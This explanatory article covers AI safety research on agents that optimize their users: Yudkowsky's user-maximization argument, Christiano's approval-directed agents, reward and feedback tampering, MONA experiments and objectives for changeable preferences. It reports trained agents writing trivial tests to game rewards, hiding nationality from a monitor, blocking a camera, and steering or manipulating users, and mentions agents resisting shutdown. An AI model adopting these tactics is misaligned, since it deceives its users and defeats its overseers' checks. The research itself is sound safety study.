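# User maximization: agents that optimize their users instead of serving them

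## Yudkowsky's argument: a user inside the formula becomes a target

User maximization is the mistake of telling an AI system to maximize a quantity that depends on what the user says or does. The system can then raise the quantity by changing the user, which may be easier than doing the work. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety and co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described the mistake on 31 March 2016 in a page for Arbital, a reference site that its makers hoped would succeed Wikipedia. The project ended in 2017, and *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* describes how the LessWrong team later moved its articles to their forum. The page consists of a one-line summary and three sentences, about a hundred words in all.

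Understanding Yudkowsky's argument requires some vocabulary. A reward is a number that scores how well an AI system is doing, and designers typically build or train the system to collect as much of it as possible. A policy is a rule that determines what the system does in each situation it might meet. Argmax is mathematical shorthand for the option that gives a formula its highest value. If three restaurants have ratings of 3.1, 4.6 and 4.0, the maximum is 4.6 and the argmax is the second restaurant. An agent defined by an argmax takes the top-scoring option, regardless of how that option came to score highest. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) defines an instrumental goal as one that an agent pursues as a means to an end and not for its own sake. A driver who buys petrol in order to get to work is pursuing an instrumental goal.

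Now suppose a designer has defined an AI by an argmax over some quantity X, or has given it the instruction "optimize X", and X has an interaction with the user as one of its parts. In that case, writes Yudkowsky (2016), in *User maximization*, "you've just told the AI to optimize the user". (Strictly, the search runs over policies and X is the score each policy gets. His own example puts it that way.)

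### Easier instructions

The example is an AI that chooses the policy that maximizes the probability X that it carries out the user's instructions. Whether this amounts to obedience depends on which instructions count. They may be, in Yudkowsky's words, "a variable inside the formula for X rather than a constant outside it". If so, X is higher when the user asks for less.

He gives no numbers, so the ones here are illustrative. A user asks an AI to repair an old accounting program, which it can do 60% of the time. If the user had asked for a written list of the program's faults instead, the AI would have succeeded 99% of the time. Before starting, the AI can try to persuade the user to want the list instead. This works 80% of the time. When it fails, the AI returns to the repair and still has a 60% chance of success.

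| What X measures | Start on the repair | Try to steer the user first |
|---|---|---|
| The AI carries out whatever the user instructs | 0.6 | 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.912 |
| The AI carries out the original request | 0.6 | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 |

Steering scores much higher when the instructions are inside the formula. An honest AI would have to raise its success rate at repairs from 60% to above 91% to do as well, and both kinds of improvement count equally in the formula. The AI doesn't have to be very persuasive, because an argmax picks the highest-scoring option however small its lead. If an attempt to steer works with probability q, steering adds 0.39 × q to the score, which is positive for any q above zero as long as a failed attempt doesn't lower the score.

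The reason lies in the formula for X, which is a sum over every instruction the user might end up giving. Each term multiplies the probability that the user gives that instruction by the probability that the AI then carries it out. The AI's policy affects both probabilities. Specifying the original request in advance removes the first probability and leaves only the second, which measures the AI's competence.

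The figure of 0.12 assumes that the AI drops the repair once the user has switched. If it pressed on with the repair regardless, steering would score 0.6, the same as not steering. Either way it gains nothing by persuasion. (Fixing the request has its own price, since people also change their minds for good reasons, and an AI that obeys the latest instruction while being scored on the first would gain by holding them to it.)

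Five years later Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, turned this kind of inspection into a theorem. They draw a decision problem as a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from the agent's decision to the things it affects, and from those to the agent's score, which they call utility. Suppose the agent could choose how its decision affects one variable in the diagram, separately from everything else the decision affects. If that choice would matter to its score for every optimal policy, the agent has what they call an instrumental control incentive on that variable. A diagram allows for such an incentive exactly when an unbroken path of arrows leads from the decision, through the variable, to the utility. In the repair case the path goes from the AI's messages, through the user's instruction, to X.

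A path shows only that an incentive can arise. If the list of faults were as hard to produce as the repair, with a 60% chance of success for each, all the arrows would remain, but steering would score 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.6 and gain nothing. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot compare the strength of different incentives. That comparison requires numbers, or at least a guess about how persuadable people are and how much easier the alternatives would be.

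### Ratings, surveys, clicks and buttons

Yudkowsky's page discusses only instructions, but designers tend to use other signals, such as approval ratings, reported satisfaction, clicks and button presses. For each of these, one can likewise ask which part of X the user supplies and how the agent could most easily change it.

A user who gives an approval rating judges the work by what they can see of it, so the easiest way to raise the rating is to improve what they see. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) lists approval, along with clicks and watch time, among the kinds of human feedback that a system could game through manipulation. Satisfying a score through appearances can take little cunning. In a comment under another of Yudkowsky's Arbital pages, *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (2016), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano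 repeated a story from the roboticist Chelsea Finn about a system that was supposed to put a block in a slot. It placed the block so that it appeared to the cameras to be in the slot when it was far away. As Christiano remembered it, the researchers fixed the problem by adding data on the position of the robot's joints. The system had only cameras to fool, but a human rater who sees only part of the work is in much the same position.

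An AI can raise a user's reported satisfaction by changing what the user wants as well as what the user gets. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a hypothetical personal assistant that learns from the user's answers to the question "how satisfied are you with the current situation?" The assistant could get better answers by getting the user hooked on addictive games. The user's preferences would then be easier to predict, and so easier to satisfy, and the ratings would be higher overall, though the same person might have refused the arrangement at the start. In the paper's mathematical version, the true reward is the user's satisfaction according to idealized preferences, as they stood before any manipulation. A separate "corruption function" converts this reward into the report that the agent receives. The agent learns from the report, which it can raise through the corruption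 as well as by increasing the true satisfaction.

A user's clicks depend on opinions and moods that earlier posts have already affected. Everitt and colleagues suggest that a more emotional user may be easier to predict, so a recommender could raise its click rate by showing posts that stir strong feelings. Their remedy resembles Yudkowsky's constant. The designer scores each post by the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the user's original preferences, rather than by real clicks. The system then still has a reason to find posts the user would like, but no longer has a reason to change what the user likes. The prediction has to be about the original user, because if the model took in the effects of earlier posts, the user's changed opinions would again influence the score.

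The button example comes from another of Yudkowsky's pages, *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, where he imagines teaching an AI to put a strawberry on a pedestal. One person shows the AI examples, and a second, User2, presses a button on seeing a strawberry there. User2 contributes to the score by pressing the button, and the AI can get that press without a real strawberry. It could fool User2 with a plastic one, send a small robot to hit the button, or change User2's brain.

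This case is harder than the others because nobody wrote User2 into the goal. The AI is supposed to learn the concept "strawberry" from the pattern of presses, but "whatever gets the button pressed" fits that pattern better. If User2 once slips on a banana peel and accidentally presses the button for a scarf, a theory about User2 and the control room can explain the press, but a theory about strawberries can't. Yudkowsky concludes that a sufficiently capable learner looking for the most accurate explanation of the labels will always find one that includes the person giving them. The advice to look for the user in the formula therefore works best when someone has written the formula down, because a designer can find no user in a training objective and still end up with an AI whose learned goal includes one.

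### The wider claim about user manipulation

Arbital files its page on user maximization under a broader one, *User manipulation*, which concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI able to work across more or less any domain. Yudkowsky argues there that if an AGI has any goal whose achievement involves steps that interact with its programmers or users, then by default it has an instrumental incentive to optimize those people. For example, an AGI that aims to improve itself benefits if its programmers do not interfere. Another example is a Task AGI, his term for a system that carries out limited jobs its users give it. Even after its makers have got it to take instructions, it will predict more success in futures where the instructions are easier.

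The narrower page examines the second illustration. In user maximization, the person is part of the score itself, and a designer can spot this by reading the formula. User manipulation also covers people who can affect a score that never mentions them. The usual example in this literature is a machine that maximizes paperclips. Its formula counts paperclips, but programmers can switch it off, and it makes more paperclips if they don't. Arbital's *Averting instrumental pressures* lists pressures that almost any goal creates, including the pressure to make programmers believe that the AGI is safely aligned whether or not it is.

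It follows that moving the instructions outside the formula deals with less than one might hope. Take the repair job again, with the original request now fixed. Suppose the AI's chance of success would rise from 60% to 90% if the user gave it access to the company's servers, and that asking for access works half the time. Asking scores 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.75, against 0.6 for getting on with the job. The AI still does better by influencing the user. It has merely lost its reason to influence what the user wants done. (Most people would not mind being asked for a password. They would mind being frightened into handing one over, and the score is the same for any method that works equally often.)

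### What the argument assumes and leaves open

The argument requires an agent that can affect the user and predict the effect well enough. Neither page states this explicitly, but the word "forecast" in Yudkowsky's account of the Task AGI presupposes it. Without that influence, q in the repair example falls to zero, and steering the user has no advantage. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about real systems: a system will probably have no incentive to change people if its outputs barely affect them, but it often will if influencing them is easy.

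Yudkowsky also assumes that the agent is a real maximizer, which finds the best policy and follows it. Trained systems fall short of that. Carroll and colleagues list ordinary reasons a system might never act on an incentive, including too little data, too little training and a learning process that settles on a merely decent strategy. But under their definition, a system can have an incentive without reasoning about anybody. The behaviour only has to increase the reward during training, which then tends to reinforce it. Foresight is therefore less essential than it appears on Yudkowsky's page, and experiments are needed to find out how often real systems behave this way.

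Neither page defines manipulation, which matters because steering a user is sometimes just good advice. Suppose the repaired program would be worth 10 to the user, on some scale, and the list of faults only 3. Without steering, the user can expect 0.6 × 10 = 6. With steering, the expectation drops to about 3.6. But if the list is worth 8, because the user mainly needed to know whether to replace the program, steering raises the expectation to about 7.5, and a decent human consultant would have suggested the same thing. X is 0.912 in both cases. The formula has no term for how much the user benefits or whether the AI persuaded by telling the truth, so an argmax picks honest advice only when that is the most effective option.

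Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sorts most existing accounts into three groups, which treat manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure. Each has cases it handles badly. Most people call nagging and guilt trips manipulative even though they are hard to miss, which counts against defining manipulation as hidden influence. Some writers deny that a definition is possible. The alignment literature has done no better so far, according to the review in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, which points out that even true information can change what a person wants. A rule against changing the user's mind would therefore also forbid informing the user.

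*User manipulation* includes the phrase "unless otherwise averted" but doesn't explain how to avert the problem. Arbital says that designers might analyse such pressures one at a time, and that a general method for eliminating them would be a big step forward, but it doesn't offer one. It also warns that if designers forbid one bad strategy, a capable optimizer may settle on the nearest one that nobody thought to forbid. Christiano, commenting on the list of open problems, would have started differently. If a user said "paint all the cars pink", his AI would treat the sentence as evidence about which individual steps the user would approve of, and would choose its steps by that approval.

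## Christiano's answer: let the overseer's present judgement choose

Christiano first proposed this way of choosing steps in 2014. Arbital's *Approval directed agents* describes it using a human overseer called Hugh and an agent called Arthur. Before acting, Arthur estimates how Hugh would rate each available action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Christiano wants this argmax to treat Hugh's judgement as a constant. Hugh rates actions that Arthur has not yet taken, so an action can't improve its own rating by changing Hugh first. This distinguishes the proposal from the mistake Yudkowsky warned of, which also involves an argmax over something a person supplies.

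### The case for approval

Arthur does only what looks good to both of them, so the weaker of the two limits the quality of his decisions. Christiano argues that Hugh still has reason to use Arthur instead of doing the work himself, because the rating is hypothetical. Arthur predicts it, so Hugh can oversee many such agents while he rests. The imagined Hugh can also spend hours, with assistants and powerful computers to help, on a decision that the real Hugh would have to make in seconds. And he can judge very small decisions. If he rates a chess program's choices about which lines to explore, instead of its final moves, billions of sensible choices may add up to much better chess than Hugh plays.

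Judging an action also takes less knowledge than judging a goal. Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, a later essay by Christiano, gives the example of an AI choosing between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Hugh only has to work out which box is the better bet given what the AI knows, so he doesn't have to know where the diamond is. Writing down a goal for a very powerful AI, by contrast, might require him to decide what he wants from the next billion years.

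Christiano is optimistic mainly because mistakes should do limited damage. If Hugh feels apathetic and rates proposals carelessly, Arthur works carelessly too, and Hugh notices unless he has approved of hiding the problem. An agent with a slightly wrong goal is more dangerous, because it has a reason to conceal the error from anyone who might correct it. Arthur also switches off if Hugh would give that option the highest rating, even if Arthur believes he could serve Hugh better by staying on.

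Hugh's ratings still have to reflect how bad each mistake is. In one of Christiano's examples, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and believes Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh always rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives. Hugh can prevent this by giving a very low rating to driving onto a bridge that will collapse and only a slightly low one to needless caution.

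### Two problems of wireheading

An agent is wireheading when it gets its reward by interfering with whatever supplies the reward. Abram Demski (2018), in *Stable Pointers to Value II*, separated an easy version of the problem from a hard one. In the easy version, software supplies the reward, and an agent that tries to maximize the software's output will edit the software to output a bigger number. The solution is to have the agent judge its plans with its current scoring formula, or utility function. A plan to rewrite the formula usually scores badly under the current one, because it achieves nothing that counts toward the score.

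The hard problem arises when the standard is a human being, whom the agent can deceive or manipulate. Approval-direction adapts the earlier solution by using the current human's judgement in place of the current utility function. Someone who has not been brainwashed will usually give a low rating to a plan to brainwash them.

The same division appears in research on reward tampering, the subject of *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019). Demski's easy problem corresponds to reward-function tampering, and his hard problem to feedback tampering, which *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) defines as influencing the users who train a learned reward model. A third kind, input tampering, fits neither of his categories because it changes neither the formula nor the human. For example, an agent might hold a photograph of a finished bridge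 in front of its own camera.

To see what present judgement achieves, suppose Hugh asks Arthur to invest his savings, and Arthur comes up with three plans. The ratings are invented.

| Plan | Rating by today's Hugh | Rating after the plan has run |
|---|---|---|
| Honest service: a dull, sound portfolio | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Brainwashing Hugh to love whatever Arthur does | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| A fund with a serious fault Hugh can't see | 0.95 | 0.95 |

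Neither agent picks honest service. An agent that maximizes Hugh's later rating picks brainwashing. An approval-directed agent rejects brainwashing, because Hugh rates it 0.02 today, but picks the faulty fund. Hugh still rates the fund highly because its losses have not yet surfaced.

A more capable agent can make this worse. If one plan in a thousand has a hidden fault of this kind, an agent that considers ten plans has about a 1% chance of finding a faulty one, while an agent that considers ten thousand will almost certainly find one and choose it.

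### When Hugh gives the rating

So far Arthur has somehow known what today's Hugh would think. The least comfortable case for Christiano is where Arthur must learn this from examples. At each step Arthur predicts a rating for every action and takes the one with the highest predicted rating. Hugh may later rate any action at any past step, including actions Arthur didn't take, and Arthur updates his predictions. A clever Arthur eventually works out that the "approval" he is predicting is whatever rating Hugh later enters.

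Christiano maintains that Arthur will still not try to manipulate those entries. He contrasts Arthur with AIXI, a theoretical model of an ideal learner that predicts its future rewards and acts to maximize them. AIXI would influence Hugh today if doing so increased tomorrow's rewards. At each step, Arthur considers only the rating for that step's action, and he treats that rating as a fact to predict.

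Hugh enters the rating after the action has affected him. If Arthur judges each plan by predicting what Hugh will say once it is carried out, he is using the right-hand column of the table, and brainwashing scores highest. For Christiano's claim to hold, Arthur must therefore make his forecast without assuming that he takes the action in question. Even then, as Christiano notes in a parenthesis, the forecast depends on what Arthur expects himself to do.

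The table's numbers show how much this matters. Leave the faulty fund aside, and assume that a brainwashed Hugh would still give honest service 0.70. If Arthur thinks he will brainwash Hugh with probability p, his forecast for the rating of brainwashing is 0.02 × (1 − p) + 1.00 × p, or 0.02 + 0.98p. This exceeds 0.70 once p is above about 0.69. An Arthur who expects to behave well therefore has no reason to do otherwise, but an Arthur who is fairly sure he will brainwash Hugh has a reason to go ahead. The claim survives only with the right kind of forecast and the right starting expectations. (Christiano himself wouldn't use this version where the stakes were high.)

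In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) tested the same distinction in REALab, a simulated world from the team that imagined the personal assistant with its addictive games. An agent collects apples, and the distance between two blocks records its feedback, so the agent can change its own score by pushing the blocks. An agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning (RL), which learns by trial and error to increase its total reward, tampered in 78% of episodes and collected very few apples.

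Agents trained on approval for each action did better, but still tampered in 18% or 26% of episodes, depending on the algorithm. They didn't seek out the blocks, but used them if they came across them on the way to an apple. The feedback arrived after the action, so tampering could still raise its own rating. Uesato and colleagues then had the agent take one action at each step and ask for a rating of another, which it had drawn independently. The agent learned only from that rating, and tampering fell to 6% and 12%. An agent with a reward it couldn't corrupt also registered 6%, presumably by accident.

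Uesato and colleagues' proof that this "decoupled approval" works assumes that tampering raises every rating by the same amount. If brainwashing added 0.98 to Hugh's rating of everything, honest service would still be rated higher. But in the table, brainwashing improves Hugh's opinion of brainwashing in particular. They call such actions self-aggrandizing, and accept that their assumption is too strong for many real settings. They suspect the method might still work if the agent rarely tries such actions, as the threshold of 0.69 also suggests.

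### Faults the overseer can't see

None of this helps with the faulty fund, which Hugh likes before and after. Christiano's reply is internal approval-direction, which means Arthur should also choose the steps of his own thinking by approval. He would run a calculation because Hugh would rate running it highly, not because it helps him find a top-rated plan. Hugh would approve of "check each fund's fees", but probably not of "look for funds whose weaknesses Hugh will miss". An agent built this way might still pick a bad fund by accident, but it wouldn't try to exploit errors in Hugh's ratings.

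The later Arbital essay puts this more formally. Christiano prefers to give each internal decision its own rating, if that is workable, rather than judge it by how much it raises the rating of the final action. The agent can't get a rating for every operation, because checking Hugh's opinion before moving a number in memory would itself require moving numbers in memory. At some level it has to follow simple rules. Christiano worries that if those rules are too crude, the system may in effect go back to maximizing the final rating.

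He also doubts whether such an agent can be built. Data about what a user approves of is scarce, unlike data about cause and effect. In the original Arbital essay, he says that probably the most important open question is whether an intelligent approval-directed agent can do without goal-directed parts inside, and he guesses that the answer depends on how AI develops. Christiano also concedes that if Hugh actually rates real proposals, training would favour proposals that distort Hugh's judgement when he merely looks at them. Some researchers consider this problem fatal.

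Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, thinks people already do something like this. Byrnes (2026), in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, doesn't believe in the training methods Christiano went on to develop, but wants to keep the underlying idea. In his example, Alex admires Hugh, who prizes honesty. Alex would love to have Hugh's approval, but he doesn't want to get it by tricking Hugh into thinking he is honest. As soon as Alex considers the plan, he imagines Hugh being appalled by it, and this puts him off even though the real Hugh would be impressed later. Byrnes attributes this to an innate reward in the human brain that he calls Approval Reward, which is still a hypothesis.

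If Byrnes is right, general intelligence is compatible with present judgement, at least some of the time. Pride is only one motive among several, though, and he accepts that Alex might deceive Hugh anyway. He also leaves open two problems that Demski had raised in some form. The first is that an AI might have to evaluate billions or trillions of plans, far more than any human could inspect. It would therefore need a learned stand-in for the overseer, which may diverge from the real person. A commenter on the post worried that nothing would then correct it. The second problem is that the agent may be unable to use ideas its overseer doesn't understand. If it wants to try something involving "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances" (a phrase Byrnes made up), the imagined overseer wouldn't know what to say. Byrnes writes that he doesn't know where the analogy leads.

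### MONA: approval in trained agents

In *MONA* (2025), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind present a training method whose aim they compare to Christiano's. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Ordinary RL credits an action with the rewards that follow it, so an agent can learn to set up a trick now and get reward from it several steps later. MONA credits each action only with its immediate reward plus an approval score, an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be in future. The agent can still learn long plans, but only by taking steps whose value the overseer can see.

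The team tried it in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a piece of code and then wrote the code, with a reward for correct tests and another for passing them. With ordinary RL, the model learned to write trivial tests that almost any code would pass. Its measured score was high, but its programs did badly on proper tests. The MONA model scored lower by the measured reward and wrote better programs. (The researchers had told the model to be a bad programmer, so that training had something to improve.)

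In the loan experiment, the model's behavior comes closer to deceiving an overseer. A model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then decided on each loan from the rewritten text alone. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the right answer perfectly, and a monitor penalized any mention of it. The model trained with ordinary RL learned to hide nationality in its tone, describing the same finances more gloomily for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA model did about as well as a model can without using nationality. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the form, the MONA model's score barely moved, while the ordinary RL model's score fell sharply. Both models had received the same feedback, so the difference came from how training assigned credit.

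In the third setting, an agent in a small grid was supposed to push one box into a hole while a camera monitored it. The agent trained with ordinary RL learned to block the camera and push in two boxes, while the agent trained with MONA pushed in only one.

The method depends on where the approval comes from. In a variant of the loan task, the researchers had a frozen copy of the model finish the job and used the result as the approval score. The agent again learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summary, which nudged the frozen copy. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on how it turns out, which is the distinction between the table's two columns.

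MONA doesn't deal with the faulty fund either. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to influence later rewards, but it still has an incentive to influence the current approval, for example by making a rater expect good results from a bad action. A flattering answer can do that in one step. The method can also discourage good actions whose value the overseer doesn't see. "Move 37", which DeepMind's program AlphaGo played and expert Go players first took for a blunder, would probably have got poor approval. Under ideal conditions a MONA agent can do at least as well as the expert whose judgement supplies the approval, and sometimes better, but the team still doesn't recommend the method for the systems of early 2025.

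In all these experiments the approval was either quite reliable or deliberately limited, but Byrnes's first problem is about a learned stand-in that may be wrong in ways nobody planned. Heath, an independent researcher, made a small start on this problem in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026). In DeepMind's released data from the camera task, an agent trained with ordinary RL cheated 91.5% of the time, while a MONA agent with perfect approval never cheated and did the job properly 99.9% of the time. Heath replaced the perfect approval with two simple classifiers, one predicting good behaviour and the other cheating, and used the difference between their outputs as the score.

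The best such agent never cheated, but it did the job properly only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most of the results come from single runs. Heath acknowledges that an agent that can barely push one box has few chances to cheat by pushing two. Longer training might make it competent or teach it to block the camera.

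## Rewriting the objective: whose preferences count when they can be changed

Scoring an AI by the user's original request and choosing its actions by the overseer's present approval both rely on a person's wishes at one moment. But people change, and an AI that talks to them every day may be part of the reason. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any requests she later makes for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and help her order fast food. The assistant has to choose which of the two requests to follow. If its makers trained it to maximize her future satisfaction, it may have learned that soothing her worries satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well, in which case it is partly responsible for her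 wanting fast food.

Carroll and his co-authors compare eight ways of deciding which version of a person should judge the AI. They find that each either rewards influence the person may not want or makes the AI too cautious to be very useful.

### A model in which the person can change

Researchers usually describe an AI's task as a Markov decision process. At each step the AI is in a state s, takes an action a, receives a reward and moves to a new state s′. The rule that assigns rewards never changes. Carroll and colleagues replace this single rule with a family of rules, one for each "cognitive state" θ the person might be in. A cognitive state includes anything that affects how the person judges the AI, including beliefs, moods and preferences. The reward becomes R(s, a, s′; θ), so the same person can score the same action differently in different cognitive states. The AI's action can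 also change θ before the next step.

Deciding whether an AI has influenced someone requires a comparison. Here the comparison is with a policy of doing nothing. Each policy makes some sequences of cognitive states θ₀, θ₁, θ₂ and so on more likely than others. A policy influences the person if its probabilities for these sequences differ from those under the do-nothing policy. An objective has an influence incentive if every policy that is best by that objective influences the person. (If even one of the top-scoring policies leaves the person's development alone, the objective has no influence incentive by this definition.)

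The main example concerns Bob. At each step an AI can show him conspiracy theories, which makes him a conspiracy theorist by the next step, or do nothing, which returns him to normal. Ordinary Bob rates being shown this material at −100, while Bob the conspiracy theorist rates it at +100. If doing nothing is worth 0 to both of them, an AI that starts with ordinary Bob and shows him conspiracy theories at every step gets these totals:

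| Optimization horizon | Real-time reward | Final reward | Initial reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | −100 | +100 | −100 |
| Two steps | 0 | +200 | −200 |
| Three steps | +100 | +300 | −300 |

Under real-time reward, Bob grades each step as the person he is at that step. The first step gives the AI a reward of −100 and every later step gives +100, so its total is zero after two steps and positive after three. A stronger dislike would only delay this. If ordinary Bob rated the first exposure at −10,000, the total would become positive at 102 steps. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for simple settings in which the change is permanent. If the changed person gives a higher average reward in the long run than the AI could get by leaving them unchanged, a long enough horizon always creates an influence incentive.

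Having ordinary Bob complain more loudly, in proportion to the number of steps ahead, wouldn't solve the problem, because the other Bob could inflate his ratings too, and the escalation would never end. The argument that converting Bob is right if he really does enjoy the later steps so much assumes that the two Bobs use the same scale. A second example shows what can go wrong when they don't. A person normally rates being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0. Once influenced, they rate them at 25 and 20. Both versions prefer to be left alone, by the same margin. Over three steps, leaving them alone earns 15, but influencing them twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. In this pure case of user maximization, the AI does something that neither version wants because it turns the person into a more generous grader.

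Final reward scores every step, including those before Bob's conversion, by the preferences he has at the end. This rewards manipulation even when there is only one step. Carroll and his co-authors consider reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way of training chatbots, close to this objective because raters compare answers after reading them. They consider recommenders trained by reinforcement learning close to real-time reward because each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment.

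Initial reward evaluates everything by the preferences Bob had at the start. It is the only one of the three objectives under which the agent leaves him alone at a horizon of three steps.

### Fixing the person's first wishes

Initial reward is the same remedy as keeping the instructions outside the formula. Whether it gives a good result depends on what Bob is like when the AI first meets him. If he is already a conspiracy theorist, showing him more conspiracy theories earns 100 at every step by his initial standards, so the AI keeps showing them. If he recovers, the AI has a reason to convert him back, whatever he now says he wants.

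Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Their more realistic case is a therapy chatbot whose designers first learn a user's preferences and then train it to satisfy them over many conversations. If the user initially endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot may encourage them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Asking about his preferences again every few months may not help, because by then he may want more of the same encouragement.

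An AI that serves a person's initial preferences can still change that person. Carroll and his co-authors adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man named Derek has one great ambition: to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to, and by his initial preferences, encouraging him is the best thing it can do. Once Derek lives as a poet, he hates it and rates each further step at −10. The assistant keeps encouraging him anyway, because only his initial preferences count toward its objective.

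Derek's preferences change as a side effect of the life he asked for, and the assistant gains nothing from the change. Keeping the user's preferences constant in the objective therefore removes the reward for changing them, but they can still change.

### The eight objectives

The other five objectives try to avoid these outcomes by choosing a different judge or by limiting what the AI may do.

| Objective | Who grades each step | Main failing |
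|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as they are at that step | Rewards turning the person into an easier grader |
| Final reward | The person as they end up | Rewards manipulation even with a single step |
| Initial reward | The person as they were at the start | Reward lock-in, and can still change the person, as with Derek |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have been at that step had the AI done nothing | The AI can't help anyone do better than they would have alone, and it still pushes Derek into poetry |
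| Constrained real-time reward | The person as they are, but the AI may not alter how they develop | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person as they are, for the next step only | Still allows quick tricks, and limits what the AI can do |
| Privileged reward | One version that the designers consider correct | Someone has to choose it, and serving it may still change the person |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | Often allows only inaction |

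ParetoUD, where UD stands for "unambiguous desirability", is one of the paper's own proposals. It rules out a policy if any version of the person that the AI could bring about would consider that policy worse than doing nothing. The AI then picks a remaining policy for which no other remaining policy is better for one version without being worse for another. Unlike the constrained objective, this permits influence when all the versions welcome it.

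Giving everyone a veto protects people well but leaves little room to act. Ordinary Bob vetoes any plan that includes conspiracy theories, and the only alternative is to do nothing. Ambitious Derek would like to be pushed, but the unhappy poet he would become vetoes it. In the paper's five worked examples, constrained real-time reward always selects the default action, and ParetoUD selects it in four.

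The fifth example raises doubts about the veto itself. Charlie aims to drink two units of water a day but always drinks one unit less than he aims for. An AI can make him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three and drinks two. Every version of Charlie prefers this to inaction, because each thinks drinking two units is better than drinking one, so ParetoUD selects it. But Charlie's rating of his own situation falls from −1 to −5, since he is now more anxious and still short of his target. Carroll and his co-authors admit that the example is implausible and mark the verdict as hard to assess.

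They also have a reason to doubt that a ninth formula would do better. Diana's AI trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her in peace. When tired, she would rather it left her in peace, but once energized she is glad of the nudge. With the numbers the paper uses, her case is mathematically identical to Bob's. Many people would nonetheless want the AI to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, and no formula that uses only those numbers can do both. (Some would say that the trainer should respect tired Diana's wishes too.)

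### Shorter and longer horizons

A designer could instead keep real-time reward and shorten the optimization horizon. This prevents some influence, because an agent that looks only three steps ahead can't learn a scheme that needs ten. The agent also has less time to make up the reward it loses by carrying out a shorter scheme, which is why Bob is safe from an AI with a horizon of one step.

A longer planning horizon can discourage clickbait. A misleading headline earns more clicks now, but it disillusions the user, who then clicks less. A recommender that plans only one step ahead always chooses clickbait, because the lost clicks fall outside its horizon. One that plans further ahead serves ordinary news until its last step, then posts clickbait because there are no later clicks to lose. Carroll and colleagues say that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer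 horizons, but they warn that the same change could let a recommender learn to make users addicted, a strategy that takes time to work.

The best horizon for avoiding one kind of influence may therefore be the worst for another, and even a single kind can be optimal at some horizons but not at shorter or longer ones. In one of their constructed cases, influencing the person gives a reward of -10 at each of the first two steps and then 9, 8, 7 and so on, while leaving them alone gives a steady 1. Influence is the better choice at horizons from 6 to 15 steps, but not at 5 or 16. In another constructed case, it is the better choice at every odd horizon and never at an even one, though they don't expect to meet such a case in practice.

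### Ignoring the route through the user's opinions

A more targeted repair is to break the causal path that runs through the user's opinions, which is the kind of path Everitt and his co-authors look for in their diagrams. Initial reward breaks it, because the user's later opinions no longer affect the score. The assistant then has no incentive, by their definition, to control what Derek thinks of poetry, but it still has an influence incentive by the definition in Carroll's paper, since every optimal policy changes him.

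The two definitions give different answers whenever the change is a side effect. Carroll and colleagues imagine an agent rewarded only for acting at random. Its actions would probably still affect any people around it, even though their opinions contribute nothing to its score. The diagrams show what an agent could gain by controlling, which is useful to a designer trying to remove a motive, but the broader definition is more useful for predicting what will happen to the user.

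In 2022, Sebastian Farquhar, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt proposed path-specific objectives, a way to remove an agent's motive to change its users. The designer marks part of the world, such as a user's political opinions, as off limits, and the agent gets credit only for effects that don't pass through that part. A recommender would choose posts as if they had no effect on how the user's opinions develop, so it would get no credit for extra clicks that came from radicalizing the user. Carroll and his co-authors class this approach with natural shifts reward.

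The recommender might still radicalize people by accident. The proposal works best where accidental changes are fairly harmless compared with ones the agent has a reason to pursue, which Farquhar and colleagues call stability. Carroll and colleagues point out that Farquhar and colleagues' own simulation of a recommender suggests many real settings lack stability, and the simulation is part of why Carroll and colleagues prefer a broader definition.

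All three approaches need information that a designer may not have. To use the diagrams, the designer has to know what affects what, though not by how much. For path-specific objectives, the designer also has to decide what is off limits and forecast how it would develop without the agent. Carroll's test needs a do-nothing policy to compare against, but a recommender always has to show something. The clickbait example uses ordinary news as the default, which Carroll and his co-authors call somewhat arbitrary. The eight objectives also assume that the designer knows every version of the person and how each would rate every action. Carroll and his co-authors accept that nobody has this knowledge, but argue that assuming it strengthens their conclusion, because the difficulty persists even for a designer who has it.

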